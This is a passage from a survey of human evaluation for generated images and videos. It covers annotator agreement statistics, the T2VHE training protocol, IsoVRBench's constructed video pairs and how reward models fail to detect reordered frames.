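This project also measured whether people mark the same places. Sixteen other annotators drew boxes on the test images from scratch. Two boxes counted as a match if their overlap was at least half of the total area they covered. The F1 score, which equals the share of boxes that match if both sides draw equally many, was about 28% for visual defects and 41% for mismatches with the prompt. When an overlap of one tenth was enough, the scores were 46% and 56%. People therefore agree far less about where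 the faults are than the brush results might suggest. Boxes outline faults only roughly, so some of the disagreement is just about size.

Zhang and colleagues chose boxes because the disks in RichHF-18K have a fixed radius, whatever the size of the fault. They trained a detector on the boxes and used it to penalise faulty regions while training the generator FLUX.1-dev. Before this training, a fake-image detector gave the generator's images an average probability of 0.21 of being real. Training with an ordinary reward model alone lowered this to 0.15, and adding the penalties raised it to 0.23. To repair images, the team gave the detected boxes and descriptions to an image editor. Annotators preferred these repairs to ones guided by a heat map 11% of the time, preferred the heat-map repairs 4% of the time, and saw no difference in the other 85%.

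Marks may not always be the best guide to fixing an image. *RPO* (2025) compared editing instructions derived from RichHF-18K's marks with instructions derived from written critiques, using reward models to score the edited images. It then adopted the critiques.

### Edited images

When a model edits an existing picture on request, annotators also have to compare two pictures and notice changes that nobody asked for. For *EditRefiner* (Xu, Duan and colleagues, 2026), annotators marked 15,287 edited images with disks, as in RichHF-18K, and with boxes. They drew 60,318 boxes around visual defects and 80,345 around failures to follow the instruction. Fifteen people then scored each image. They could see these marks, which probably made their scores more alike.

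Agreement about edited images also depends on the question. In *EditReward* (2025), alpha was 0.67 for how well an edit followed the instruction and 0.60 for visual quality. *EditScore* (2025) found that annotators were more consistent when they worked in pairs, because a person working alone easily overlooks small distortions in the background. This suggests that some disagreement comes from missed flaws rather than differences in taste.

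*EditInspector* (2025) reports average agreement of 80% to 86% on itemised questions, but all three annotators agreed on only 42% to 57% of edits. These figures are consistent only if the average measures how often a label matched the majority. Any two annotators would then have agreed about 60% to 70% of the time, no more often than annotators in the 2023 datasets did when choosing the better image overall.

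### When the parts do not add up

Itemised questions can make annotators appear to disagree when they agree. One Gecko prompt asked for more shirts than pizzas. All three annotators seem to have noticed that the image got the quantities wrong, but they marked different words in the prompt. A majority vote on each word, as in RichHF-18K, could then leave the fault unrecorded.

Scores based on yes/no questions depend on how well the questions are written. For "a church without a steeple", one of the generated questions was whether the church had a steeple, so a correct image would lose points. For "a wood carving of an owl", the questions covered whether the image had an owl and a wood carving, but not whether the owl was the carving, so an image of a live owl on a wood carving of a bear would pass.

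Itemised forms may be barely better than plain ratings at predicting which image people choose, even when they are more reliable. Wiles and colleagues used each form's scores to predict people's side-by-side choices, which also concerned only the match to the prompt. Word marks predicted 71% of choices correctly, yes/no questions 72%, and plain ratings 71%, although the two itemised forms were more reliable than the ratings. Noise in the side-by-side choices limits how accurate all three can be.

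Overall preference is even less like a sum of separate qualities. Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025), in *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, asked more than 40 AI researchers to compare pairs of images on six qualities and overall. The overall verdict correlated strongly with every quality except whether the requested objects were present. People may care little about missing objects, or both images may usually have contained the requested objects, leaving no difference to judge. The strong correlations may be inflated, because the same person gave all seven answers for each pair, and a first impression can influence every later answer, as Hosking and colleagues found with text.

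One remedy is to learn from people's choices how much each item matters. *VisionReward* (2024) does this with a long checklist of yes/no questions. It learned a weight of 0.131 for whether the main subject is prominent and zero for whether the objects are well coordinated. A fixed weight still can't suit every image, since a malformed hand matters more in a portrait than in a crowd scene.

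## Training people to compare generated videos (T2VHE)

Faults are harder to judge in video than in still images. A hand may have five fingers at the start of a clip and six by the end. A runner may look fine in every frame but slide across the ground when the clip plays. Videos also take time to judge. *NarrLV* (2025), a long-video benchmark, reports three to six minutes of work per video. At that pace, judging both videos in every pair would take 6,500 to 13,000 hours for a dataset with as many pairs as OpenAI's summarisation dataset.

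Annotators also rely on memory, especially when they answer several questions after a single viewing. Replaying the clips helps but takes more time.

Television engineers worked on this problem decades earlier. Their international standard for testing picture quality, ITU-R BT.500, specifies viewing distance and room lighting, requires an eyesight check, and recommends short clips. But those tests mostly measure damage from compression or transmission, so viewers can compare a clip with the undamaged original. A generated video has no original, so annotators have to rely on their own idea of how it should look.

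Researchers in video generation have rarely been as careful with human evaluation. Of the 89 papers that Zhang and colleagues surveyed, 45 included human evaluation. Only eight gave instructions or examples to annotators the researchers recruited themselves, and only two used agreement between annotators to check the quality of the labels. Zhang and colleagues responded with a protocol called T2VHE (Text-to-Video Human Evaluation). Its main remedy is simply to explain to annotators what each question means before they start.

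### Six questions and three groups of annotators

In T2VHE, an annotator watches two videos made from the same prompt and answers six questions about which is better. Four have definitions that annotators should follow closely: realism and beauty, consistency over time, quality of motion, and match to the prompt. The other two, on ethical standards and overall preference, leave more room for personal judgement.

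The training consists of reading two or three points to look for under each question, each with an example and a worked analysis. For motion, one point is whether movement looks natural and obeys physical laws, and the other is whether there is enough of it. Without the second point, annotators could reasonably disagree about a video that is smooth because almost nothing happens in it.

The researchers made videos from 200 prompts with five generators available in 2024 and compared every generator with every other, which gave 2,000 pairs. They used a random 200 of these for a pilot. Five people the researchers recruited judged the pairs without training, and five did so after training. The third group were experienced workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They received the same training, and five of them judged each pair.

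The crowd workers earned five cents per pair of videos. To make the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, they would have had to watch a pair and answer six questions every 25 seconds.

### How much training helped

Training raised agreement among the recruits on every question. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for each group, followed by the reliability of five annotators' averaged answers according to the Spearman–Brown formula:

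| Question | Alpha, untrained | Alpha, trained | Average of five, untrained | Average of five, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realism and beauty | 0.224 | 0.339 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Consistency over time | 0.178 | 0.288 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Motion | 0.164 | 0.321 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Match to the prompt | 0.145 | 0.236 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Ethical standards | 0.055 | 0.107 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Overall preference | 0.195 | 0.284 | 0.55 | 0.66 |

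The last two columns treat alpha as the reliability of one annotator, which is only approximately right for choices between two videos, so they give a rough estimate of how much training helps. Matching the reliability of five trained annotators would take about eight untrained ones on overall preference and about twelve on motion. Having five annotators read a few pages of examples costs much less than hiring seven more.

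Agreement was low even after training. The alpha of 0.284 for overall preference corresponds to about 64% agreement in a forced choice with balanced answers, close to the 60.8% that Ji and colleagues found for video in *Align Anything*. It would take about ten trained annotators per pair to reach a reliability of 0.8.

T2VHE's annotators agreed less on how well videos matched the prompt than on any other question except ethics, even though prompt match should be the most factual of the six. In *GenAI-Bench*, annotators reached an alpha of 0.70 when they rated how well single videos matched their prompts. T2VHE instead asked for side-by-side choices. Gecko's annotators also agreed less on side-by-side choices than on ratings, though the gap was smaller.

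### What training changed besides agreement

The trained and untrained groups differed systematically, so averaging over more untrained annotators would not have given the same results as training. The scores below measure how well the videos match the prompt, with higher scores being better. They come from the Rao–Kupper model, which extends Bradley–Terry to allow ties.

| Generator | Untrained recruits | Trained recruits | Crowd workers |
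|---|---|---|---|
| Gen2 | 1.57 | 2.71 | 2.76 |
| Latte | 1.03 | 1.43 | 1.40 |
| Pika | 1.03 | 1.12 | 1.00 |
| TF-T2V | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Videocrafter2 | 1.24 | 0.68 | 0.51 |

Untrained annotators ranked Videocrafter2 second, while trained annotators ranked it last. Excluding ties, the scores imply that untrained annotators preferred Videocrafter2 to Latte roughly 55% of the time, and trained annotators roughly 30%. Each group's five members compared these two generators on 200 prompts, so the difference is too large to be chance. On overall preference, untrained annotators ranked Videocrafter2 third and Latte last, and trained annotators ranked them the other way around.

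Zhang and colleagues conclude that the untrained recruits had misread the definitions. After training, the recruits ranked the generators in the same order as the crowd workers on all six questions, which the team takes as evidence that trained recruits can produce labels comparable to those of paid workers. This agreement is good evidence that the labels are reliable but weaker evidence that they are valid, because both groups had studied the same definitions and examples, and a mistake in that material would have skewed both groups' rankings in the same direction. Six of the paper's authors also took part in the annotation.

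The ethics question shows that a stable ranking can fail to measure what it is meant to. Annotators hardly agreed on it, and the prompts covered subjects such as food, plants, vehicles and scenery, where ethical problems should be rare. Yet the averaged answers clearly separated the generators. On videos of plants, Gen2 scored 4.01 for ethical standards and Videocrafter2 scored 0.22, which implies that annotators who chose between them picked Gen2 about 95% of the time.

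When the trained recruits scored ethics, they were probably judging something else. Their ethics scores for the five generators are nearly the same as their scores for match to the prompt (for example, 2.57 and 2.71 for Gen2, 1.42 and 1.43 for Latte, and 0.73 and 0.68 for Videocrafter2). When a question has no visible answer, annotators may fall back on their general impression, much as Hosking and colleagues' annotators marked irrelevant texts as factually wrong. Averaging thousands of such answers would then produce a precise score that doesn't measure ethics.

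### Halving the number of comparisons

T2VHE also includes a way to skip comparisons that are unlikely to affect the ranking. Automatic measures score every video on properties such as flicker, smoothness and aesthetics. Annotators begin with 200 pairs from the prompts on which those scores are closest, because human judgement adds most there. The software then estimates each generator's strength from their answers and updates these estimates as it goes through the remaining pairs in batches. It skips some pairs at random, most of them between generators of very different strength, and can stop once the rankings settle.

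With this scheme, trained annotators judged an average of 1,068 pairs instead of 2,000 and produced the same rankings on all six questions. About three quarters of the skipped pairs involved Gen2. This made Gen2's score less precise, but its lead was so large that its rank was never in doubt. The automatic measures were worst at separating videos of food and architecture, and better with vehicles, scenery and animals.

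The scheme suits its purpose of ranking generators. A team that used the same data to train a reward model would have fewer pairs with an obvious winner, and therefore lower agreement, than in a dataset of random pairs.

### Scores or comparisons for training data

He, Jiang and colleagues (2024) collected VideoFeedback to train a video reward model called *VideoScore*. Annotators scored about 37,600 videos one at a time, on five aspects, using a four-point scale. In one trial, kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was very low. This can happen when most videos get the same one or two scores, but even then the scores do little to distinguish one video from another, which a reward model has to learn to do.

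*Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used comparisons instead. Annotators made about 182,000 comparisons on three criteria: visual quality, motion quality and match to the prompt. The resulting reward model, VideoReward, scores each criterion separately, so a video with beautiful frames but stiff movement can win on visual quality and lose on motion quality. T2VHE's ethics scores are a reason for caution, because people may not judge criteria independently even when asked about each one separately.

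### Extra annotators for disputed videos

Three projects from 2026 report much higher reliability than T2VHE. The generators had improved by then, but the projects also asked different questions and calculated reliability differently.

*WorldReasonBench* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a video generator can work out what should happen next. The generator receives a picture and an instruction and has to produce the rest of the scene, for example what happens when a person whips a tablecloth off a table. Fifteen trained annotators scored about 1,400 generated videos from 1 to 5 on reasoning, consistency over time and visual appeal. They saw eight anonymous videos for the same task on one screen and could replay each before scoring it.

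At least two people scored every video. If two scores for the same quality differed by more than one point, or three scores differed by more than two points, the team added annotators until the video had at least four ratings. It then averaged all the scores, including the original ones.

| Quality | Alpha after the extra ratings | Reliability of the averaged scores |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.723 | 0.939 |
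| Consistency over time | 0.648 | 0.903 |
| Visual appeal | 0.649 | 0.903 |
| Weighted total | 0.744 | 0.936 |

The extra ratings make the averages more stable and focus effort on the videos that need it. They probably also raise alpha a little, even if the annotators haven't improved. When a team selects a video because two scores are far apart, later scores will often fall between them, which reduces the average disagreement.

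Most of the difference from T2VHE probably comes from how much the videos varied. The 11 generators' average totals ranged from 1.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and such variation raises alpha, as it did in *GenAI-Bench*. The weighted total also combines three scores, which cancels some of the random error in each.

An alpha of 0.744 therefore doesn't mean that the preference pairs are equally reliable. Wu and colleagues derived about 6,000 pairs from the averaged scores by comparing totals for the same task, and called a pair a tie only if the totals differed by less than 0.1. If the totals have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, a reliability of 0.936 leaves a standard error of about 0.3 points for each video and 0.4 for the difference between two. Different annotators could then have reversed the winner in many of the pairs that weren't ties.

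A model judge matched the human verdict on 89.1% of pairs when the totals differed by more than 1.5 points, but on only 47.5% when they differed by 0.5 or less. Close pairs are harder for the judge, and their human labels are less certain, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the disagreement comes from the judge's mistakes and how much from noise in the labels.

The judge also saw less of each video than people did, because it received only eight frames regardless of the video's length. It ranked two versions of Sora 2 first and second. People, who watched the videos in full, ranked them fifth and sixth and put Seedance 2.0 first. Wu and colleagues attribute this difference partly to the sampling. Eight frames from a longer clip show more events, which the judge tended to treat as better reasoning, but they don't show how smoothly things move. A reward model that receives only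 a few frames also lacks this information, however carefully people labelled the motion.

### Narrow questions about emotion

In *EmoTrace-Bench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) asked annotators to judge the emotion in a video rather than say which video was better. Each prompt requested an emotion at a particular strength, such as a woman beside a fairground carousel who looks mildly or intensely amused. Annotators knew which emotion to look for, but not how strong it should be. They decided whether the video expressed it, whether it came across as weak or strong, and which of ten cues supported it, including facial expression, lighting, colour and sound.

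| Question | Agreement, first set (%) | Fleiss' kappa, first set | Agreement, second set (%) | Cohen's kappa, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the emotion present? | 85.7 | 0.65 | 81.7 | 0.54 |
| Is it weak or strong? | 77.9 | 0.50 | 75.5 | 0.50 |
| Which cues support it? | 80.8 | 0.60 | 80.2 | 0.58 |

The first set has 896 videos from two generators, and the second has 224 from a third. Both figures for the presence of an emotion are well above T2VHE's figure for overall preference. Asking whether a video shows a named emotion leaves less to interpretation than asking which video is better, and annotators judged one video at a time, so they didn't have to remember another.

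The strength of an emotion was harder to judge, especially for quiet emotions. Agreement on whether the emotion was weak or strong was 70.1% for contentment and 73.4% for awe. There is no natural point at which mild contentment becomes strong, so two people who see the same thing can still label it differently.

Detailed rules left less room for such differences in judging the cues. Annotators could count a cue only if it was directly visible or audible and clearly supported the named emotion without help from another cue. For example, a close-up alone didn't count as facial expression, and a single tear wasn't enough for sadness.

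In the same project, more and less experienced annotators labeled the same 896 videos. Two senior annotators, working independently, disagreed on 317 of 9,216 labels, or about 3%. The five other annotators had also received training, but any two of them disagreed on roughly 20% of labels. Experience with the rules seems to matter a great deal, even when everyone has read them.

When the two senior annotators later reviewed their labels, they changed 308 of them, about as many as they had originally disagreed on. Their high agreement may partly come from applying the rules in the same way, and a viewer who had never read the rules might judge the videos differently.

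### Cuts, appearance and overall preference

*MSBench* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) covers videos made of several shots. Each prompt is a short script that specifies when each shot begins, how the camera moves and how one shot changes into the next. Five annotators, all computer vision researchers, rated 780 videos from 14 generators, each on some of the qualities below. They had a written description of every point on the 1-to-5 scale and rules for separating one quality from another. Motion blur, for instance, did not count as a technical defect. Before starting, they rated a trial batch and discussed the items they disagreed on most.

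The published reliabilities, which run from 0.68 to 0.97, are for the average of all five annotators. Running the Spearman–Brown formula backwards gives the reliability of one:

| Quality | Average of five annotators | One annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Type of transition between shots | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Timing of cuts | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Camera work | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Amount of motion | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Content matches the script | 0.87 | 0.57 |
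| Faces stay the same across shots | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| People and objects stay the same | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Physical plausibility | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| Technical quality | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| Background stays the same | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| Aesthetics | 0.68 | 0.30 |

One annotator is enough to tell whether a shot dissolves or cuts to the next. A single annotator rating aesthetics is about as reliable as one of T2VHE's trained recruits was on realism and beauty, despite the detailed scale and the practice round.

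Huang and colleagues attribute the lower figures for aesthetics and backgrounds to personal taste. The figure for aesthetics could also be low because the videos differed little in aesthetic quality, which lowers reliability. The generators' average scores on an automatic aesthetic measure ranged from 80 to 98 out of 100, while their scores for transitions ranged from about 10 to 86 because some generators hardly ever changed shots.

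The project also asked annotators which of two videos was better overall, a question close to T2VHE's last one. Three annotators judged 540 pairs, including 30 that all three saw. They could not submit an answer until both videos had played to the end. On the shared pairs, agreement was 63.3% and Fleiss' kappa was 0.36. Excluding ties, two annotators made the same choice 77.0% of the time.

This is the closest comparison between the newer work and T2VHE, where alpha for overall preference was 0.284 among trained recruits and 0.297 among crowd workers. With only 30 shared pairs, the difference could easily be due to chance. The much higher figures from 2026 come from using videos of very uneven quality, asking narrow questions or averaging several people's ratings, so they are weak evidence that people have become more consistent at choosing the better of two videos.

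The annotators' choices suggest that they cared most about motion and match to the script. Huang and colleagues combined automatic measures into four scores and fitted weights to best explain the annotators' preferences. Motion and match to the script each received a weight of 0.41, visual quality 0.10 and consistency across shots 0.08. Ranking the generators by visual quality alone gave an order unrelated to the ranking from people's preferences. With equal weights, the combined score picked the preferred video in 67.1% of judgements that weren't ties, ten percentage points less often than another person would.

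## Changing one property of a video at a time (IsoVRBench)

When two annotators choose different videos, one of them may have missed a fault, or both may have seen the same things and weighed them differently. We can't tell which from ordinary preference pairs, because two separately generated videos differ in many ways at once and nobody knows for certain which is better. *IsoVRBench* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by taking a generated video, the anchor, and making a worse version of it by degrading a single property. The anchor should then be the better video, so nobody has to label the pair.

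### Eight ways to spoil a video

The anchors are five-second clips from the video generator Wan2.2-T2V-A14B. The benchmark has 1,000 pairs for each of eight changes, or interventions:

| Intervention | How the altered video differs from the anchor | Property judged |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal Shuffle | Six segments of the anchor play in a different order | Motion |
| Frame Hold | 8 to 12 frames each stay on screen until the next, so motion stutters | Motion |
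| Motion Re-gen | The generator redraws the movement between 8 or 12 fixed frames | Motion |
| Attribute Edit | The generator gets a prompt with one attribute changed or removed | Match to the original prompt |
| Reduced Steps | The generator removes noise in 8 steps instead of 50 | Visual quality |
| Aligned Weak Gen | A smaller generator continues from the anchor's first frame | Overall |
| Weak Gen (5B) | The same smaller generator works from the prompt alone | Overall |
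| Weakest Gen (1.3B) | An even smaller generator works from the prompt alone | Overall |

An intervention should meet three conditions. People have to notice the change and prefer the anchor because of it (perceptibility). The change has to leave other properties alone (confinement). The altered video has to look like something a generator might produce (plausibility), since otherwise a reward model could recognise it by an irrelevant artefact. Swapping the generator is a deliberate exception to confinement, meant to imitate the pairs in existing datasets.

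To test whether people could see the changes, annotators compared 45 altered videos with their anchors for each of the eight interventions, along with 8 control pairs that showed the same clip twice. They judged motion, visual quality and match to the prompt separately and could declare ties. They called all 64 control pairs ties. On the altered pairs, they preferred the anchor on the relevant property 347 times out of 360 (96.4%). Agreement with the intended answer was 100% for Temporal Shuffle, 93% for Frame Hold and 84% for Reduced Steps, the lowest of the eight.

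Shuffling a video creates abrupt jumps where the segments meet, and viewers can spot these without following the events, so the perfect score on shuffled videos doesn't show that people always notice when events are out of order. Li and colleagues also used only the 1,000 anchors with the most movement, because shuffling a nearly still clip changes little. Playing a clip backwards creates no jumps, and people find it harder to detect. *Which Way Does Time Flow?* (Matta, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people watched three-second clips one at a time and mistook 39% of the reversed ones for normal playback.

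The check that each edit changed only the intended property revealed a problem with asking annotators to judge properties separately. Motion Re-gen changes how things move, but annotators also rated the anchor higher for visual quality in 17 of the 20 pairs where they saw a difference. When they compared single frames from 17 such pairs, they never preferred the anchor. In a further check with 45 clips, they judged 41 pairs of frames equal. Bad movement apparently lowered their opinion of the picture itself, the same kind of spillover that Hosking and colleagues found with text.

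### The same medium, closer pairs

The project also asked people to compare three generators of similar quality, which were copies of one model, each trained with a different reward model. This time, annotators saw two copies at a time and chose an overall winner. The team used 80 prompts, which made 240 comparisons, and collected three answers for each. Annotators agreed 59.4% of the time, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.18.

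The 96.4% measures agreement with a known answer, so it isn't directly comparable to a rate of agreement between people. Two people who each match the answer 96.4% of the time, and make independent mistakes, would agree with each other about 93% of the time. The 93% and the 59% are both for video, and the difference between them is almost three times the gap between text and video in *Align Anything*.

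The question changed along with the pairs, though. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *TasteRoute*, provide a cleaner comparison. Nine annotators checked videos from recent generators for defects and then ranked them by personal preference. Tam and colleagues looked at 19,338 cases in which two annotators had each picked a winner from the same pair:

| Condition of the two videos | Agreement (%) |
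|---|---|
| An annotator rejected at least one | 83–85 |
| Both acceptable, but at least one has a defect | 64–66 |
| Both clean | 57–62 |

The annotators, the question and the medium are the same in every row. Agreement on video can therefore be well above or well below the 73% that *Align Anything* reports for text, depending on which videos people compare.

Having more differences between two videos doesn't seem to make them harder to compare. Videos from a weaker generator differ from the anchor in almost every respect, yet annotators preferred the anchor 98% to 100% of the time. A weaker generator tends to be worse at everything, so annotators have no trade-off to weigh. Close pairs are more likely to involve one, sometimes between different moments of the same clips. *DenseDPO* (Wu, Kag and colleagues, 2025) made pairs by adding noise to a real video and having a generator restore it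 twice, so that both versions had similar movement. Annotators then judged short segments separately. In over 60% of pairs, each video won at least one segment. To choose an overall winner in those pairs, annotators would have had to decide which segments mattered more.

In the comparison of three trained generators, individual annotators were more consistent than the low agreement suggests. Someone who prefers video A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. The answers broke this rule for only 5 of the 240 sets of three videos, or 2%. Suppose instead that each choice had an independent probability $q$ of being right. By the accuracy formula given earlier, 59.4% agreement implies $q \approx 0.72$. The chance of a contradiction among three choices is then

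$$q^2(1-q) + (1-q)^2q = q(1-q) \approx 0.20$$

Independent mistakes would therefore produce about ten times as many contradictions as the team found. Some influence on an annotator's judgment stayed the same across the three videos. It could be taste or a first impression that would have been different on another day. Repeating the comparisons after a few weeks would help distinguish the two.

Tam and colleagues found some evidence that annotators disagree partly because of stable differences in taste. They trained a program on each annotator's past choices and tested it on pairs where two annotators had picked opposite winners. It was right 55.2% of the time, only slightly better than the exactly 50% that a program ignoring who is choosing would get.

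Low agreement on a video dataset is therefore weak evidence that people can't judge video. The results don't rule out an effect of the medium, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose changes that people could see. A better test would vary difficulty and medium separately. Researchers could adapt Reduced Steps for this, because the number of steps controls how visible the damage is and many image generators also work in steps. They could match images and videos for damage and check whether agreement still differs.

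### What reward models fail to detect

Li and colleagues tested nine reward models and two model judges on the full benchmark. Random guessing would score 50%, and ties count as wrong.

| Intervention | Annotators (%) | VideoReward (%) | PickScore (%) | GPT-4.1 as judge (%) | Best of the nine reward models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Shuffle | 100 | 60.8 | 45.0 | 58.9 | 60.8 |
| Frame Hold | 93 | 71.6 | 54.2 | 64.7 | 71.6 |
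| Motion Re-gen | 100 | 84.7 | 68.3 | 57.5 | 84.7 |
| Attribute Edit | 98 | 74.1 | 78.0 | 71.4 | 78.9 |
| Reduced Steps | 84 | 78.5 | 68.0 | 77.1 | 80.5 |
| Aligned Weak Gen | 98 | 73.6 | 75.0 | 69.6 | 76.3 |
| Weak Gen (5B) | 98 | 77.9 | 89.6 | 85.5 | 89.6 |
| Weakest Gen (1.3B) | 100 | 64.9 | 79.4 | 76.0 | 81.6 |

Shuffled videos were among the easiest for people to judge but the hardest for reward models. Six of the nine models performed at or below chance on them. PickScore is expected to do poorly here because it scores each frame separately and has no information about order. The other models receive frames in sequence but seem to make little use of the order.

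One possible reason is that the models see too few frames. VideoReward, for example, normally receives ten from each clip. Li and colleagues therefore reran the models with between 4 and 48 frames. More frames helped the models detect stutters, but helped less with detecting events in the wrong order. Going from four frames to the most each model could handle raised accuracy by an average of 4.4 percentage points on Frame Hold and 1.5 on Temporal Shuffle. VideoReward improved a lot on both, reaching 82.3% on Frame Hold and 66.1% on Temporal Shuffle, but GPT-4.1 got 6.6 points worse on Temporal Shuffle.

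Training data are a likelier cause. If a model can predict the label from the frames in any order, training doesn't teach it to use the order. For *ORDO*, Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built training clips whose labels can't be predicted without the order. For example, one clip shows an object speeding up, and another, with the opposite label, plays the same frames in reverse, so the object slows down. Training three recent video models on 4,000 clips of this and similar kinds raised their average accuracy on four motion benchmarks by 4.9 to 7.6 points. The same training with shuffled frames changed the average by less than one point.

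Temporal Shuffle also keeps the frames identical, which makes it a stricter test than shuffling the video that accompanies a question. *Moment-Video* (2026) reports that shuffling lowered three recent models' scores by only 2.4 to 7.9 points on questions about brief events. But a small drop may just mean that the questions didn't depend much on order. *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* (2026) points out that the original answer may still be recoverable from shuffled frames.

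When a reward model fails to detect a fault, training on it can make a generator worse. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing*, repeated or froze frames in edited videos. People preferred the original over versions with repeated frames in 96% to 98% of votes, but VideoReward's motion score was highest for one of the altered versions in 98% of cases. VideoReward did much better on Frame Hold, perhaps because the edits in this study came from older models and freezing a clip hides flicker. Training one video editor on a mix of common automatic scores cut movement by 61% in clips that had real motion to begin with, while the measured match to the prompt improved. The same mix increased movement by 19% in another model, so the damage isn't inevitable.

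### Guessing the winner from the generator's name

Existing benchmarks do little to reveal the problem with frame order. Across the nine reward models, accuracy on Temporal Shuffle had no significant correlation with accuracy on any of five published benchmarks. GenAI-Bench, for instance, ranked the nine models in the same order as Weak Gen (5B), which tests whether a model can tell a stronger generator from a weaker one.

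To see how much the generator matters, Li and colleagues wrote a predictor whose only input is which two generators made the pair of videos. It picks the generator that usually wins against the other in the rest of the data. It predicted 74.1% of the human labels in GenAI-Bench, 77.4% in VideoGen-RewardBench and 78.2% in part of VBench-2.0. VideoReward, which uses the videos themselves, predicted 69.9%, 73.2% and 50.6%.

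The shortcut also works on text. *Style over Substance* (2026) tested it on written descriptions of emotions and found that judging by only the name of the system that wrote each description scored 65.5, while a trained model judge that read the text scored 66.5. A judge doesn't need to be told the name, because a simple classifier correctly identified which of seven systems had written a description 99.5% of the time from the text.

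Which generator made a video is reasonable evidence of the video's quality, but it is useless for training a generator, because the reward model then has to rank several outputs of the same generator. Relying on it can also make a reward model misjudge generators it hasn't seen. On VBench-2.0, VideoReward's scores favoured the two generators in its training data more than people did and the two new ones less, though with only four generators, this pattern would arise by chance one time in eight.

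### Training on constructed pairs

The team made another 160,000 constructed pairs and used them to train two reward models with the same architecture as VideoReward. IsoVRM-Q2 learned only from the constructed pairs. IsoVRM-VR started as VideoReward, which had already learned from human comparisons, and then trained on the constructed pairs. On new prompts, IsoVRM-Q2 picked the anchor over its shuffled version 84.9% of the time, and IsoVRM-VR did so 89.5% of the time. The architecture can evidently detect shuffled order, although these tests used the same eight interventions as the training.

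Benchmarks with human labels are a harder test, since their pairs come from different generators and nobody spoiled the videos on purpose:

| Benchmark | VideoReward: human labels (%) | IsoVRM-Q2: constructed pairs (%) | IsoVRM-VR: both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoGen-RewardBench | 73.2 | 71.5 | 73.3 |
| GenAI-Bench | 69.9 | 67.9 | 68.2 |
| VBench-2.0 | 56.3 | 60.1 | 63.5 |
| MJ-Bench-Video | 66.4 | 61.2 | 69.0 |

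IsoVRM-Q2 used no human preference labels but did nearly as well as VideoReward on two benchmarks. Adding constructed pairs to human labels helped clearly only on VBench-2.0. MJ-Bench-Video has 116 pairs, so a difference of 2.6 points there means little. Some of the gain on VBench-2.0 may come from ranking its four generators better. IsoVRM-VR's scores put the generators in the same order as people did but exaggerated the gaps between them. The weakest generator won 9.7% of its comparisons according to the scores and 28.1% according to people.

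Li and colleagues then used each reward model to train a copy of the generator Wan2.2-TI2V-5B, producing the three copies that annotators found hard to agree on.

| Reward model used in training | Human comparisons won (%) | VBench-2.0 score |
|---|---|---|
| None | not tested | 47.3 |
| VideoReward | 43.3 | 49.0 |
| IsoVRM-Q2 | 55.4 | 49.8 |
| IsoVRM-VR | 51.2 | 51.5 |

People preferred the IsoVRM-Q2 copy over the VideoReward copy 56.2% of the time, and the IsoVRM-VR copy over it 57.1% of the time. These results are about 1.6 and 1.9 standard errors from an even split, after allowing for the repeated use of the same 80 prompts. They suggest that constructed pairs can replace human labels in training, but a larger comparison could still overturn them.

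The VBench-2.0 scores are weaker evidence, because they average 18 measures and one of them accounts for most of the gain. That measure, consistency between camera views, was 33.4 for the VideoReward copy and about 70 for the IsoVRM-VR and IsoVRM-Q2 copies. Without it, IsoVRM-VR's lead over VideoReward shrinks from 2.5 points to about 0.6, and IsoVRM-Q2 scores lower than VideoReward.

### Artificial faults and overall preference

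Training the reward model to detect shuffled videos did not help the generator put events in the right order. On VBench-2.0's measure of whether movements happen in the requested order, the original generator scored 19.9, the IsoVRM-Q2 copy 17.7 and the IsoVRM-VR copy 13.8. This is probably because generators rarely produce anything like a shuffled clip. When they get the order wrong, the video is still smooth, so a reward model trained to spot abrupt jumps has nothing to penalise.

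Li and colleagues tested perceptibility and, for Motion Re-gen, confinement. They did not test plausibility, and artificial faults have worked poorly in related fields. *Towards Syn-to-Real IQA* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained to judge picture quality from artificially damaged images often do badly on real ones, partly because they learn to recognise the type of damage. *RoboAlign-R1* (2026), a project on videos of robots, combined artificially damaged videos with human-scored outputs from ten generators, on the grounds that artificial damage can't fully reproduce faults such as invented objects or impossible contact.

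A reward model can also learn an unintended rule from constructed pairs. When Li, Gao and colleagues trained one to reject frozen and stuttering videos, it could fit the training data by rewarding any movement at all, so they had to add videos with meaningless jitter to the examples it should reject. Without those videos, the model did no better than chance at telling real movement from jitter. They also had to keep its scores close to those of an earlier model trained on human ratings. Without that constraint, the correlation between its scores and people's quality ratings was 0.40 instead of 0.57.

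Single-property pairs also cannot show how much each property matters. No pair in IsoVRBench compares a smooth video with the wrong colour to a stuttering one with the right colour. When Li and colleagues trained the generator, they set the weights themselves, at 0.5 for visual quality, 0.5 for motion and 1.0 for match to the prompt.

The Bradley–Terry model doesn't supply the missing weights, because it assigns a large score difference whenever nearly everyone agrees. If 98% of people prefer the anchor to a slightly stuttering copy, the best-fitting difference is $\ln(0.98/0.02)$, or about 3.9. If 60% prefer one of two very different videos, the difference is 0.4. But the stutter may be a trivial fault that everyone notices, while the other choice may matter a great deal to the people making it. To learn how people trade one quality against another, researchers still have to show them pairs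 in which each video is better at something, and people disagree most about those pairs.

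## Expert judgements of images and illustrated answers (Multimodal RewardBench 2)

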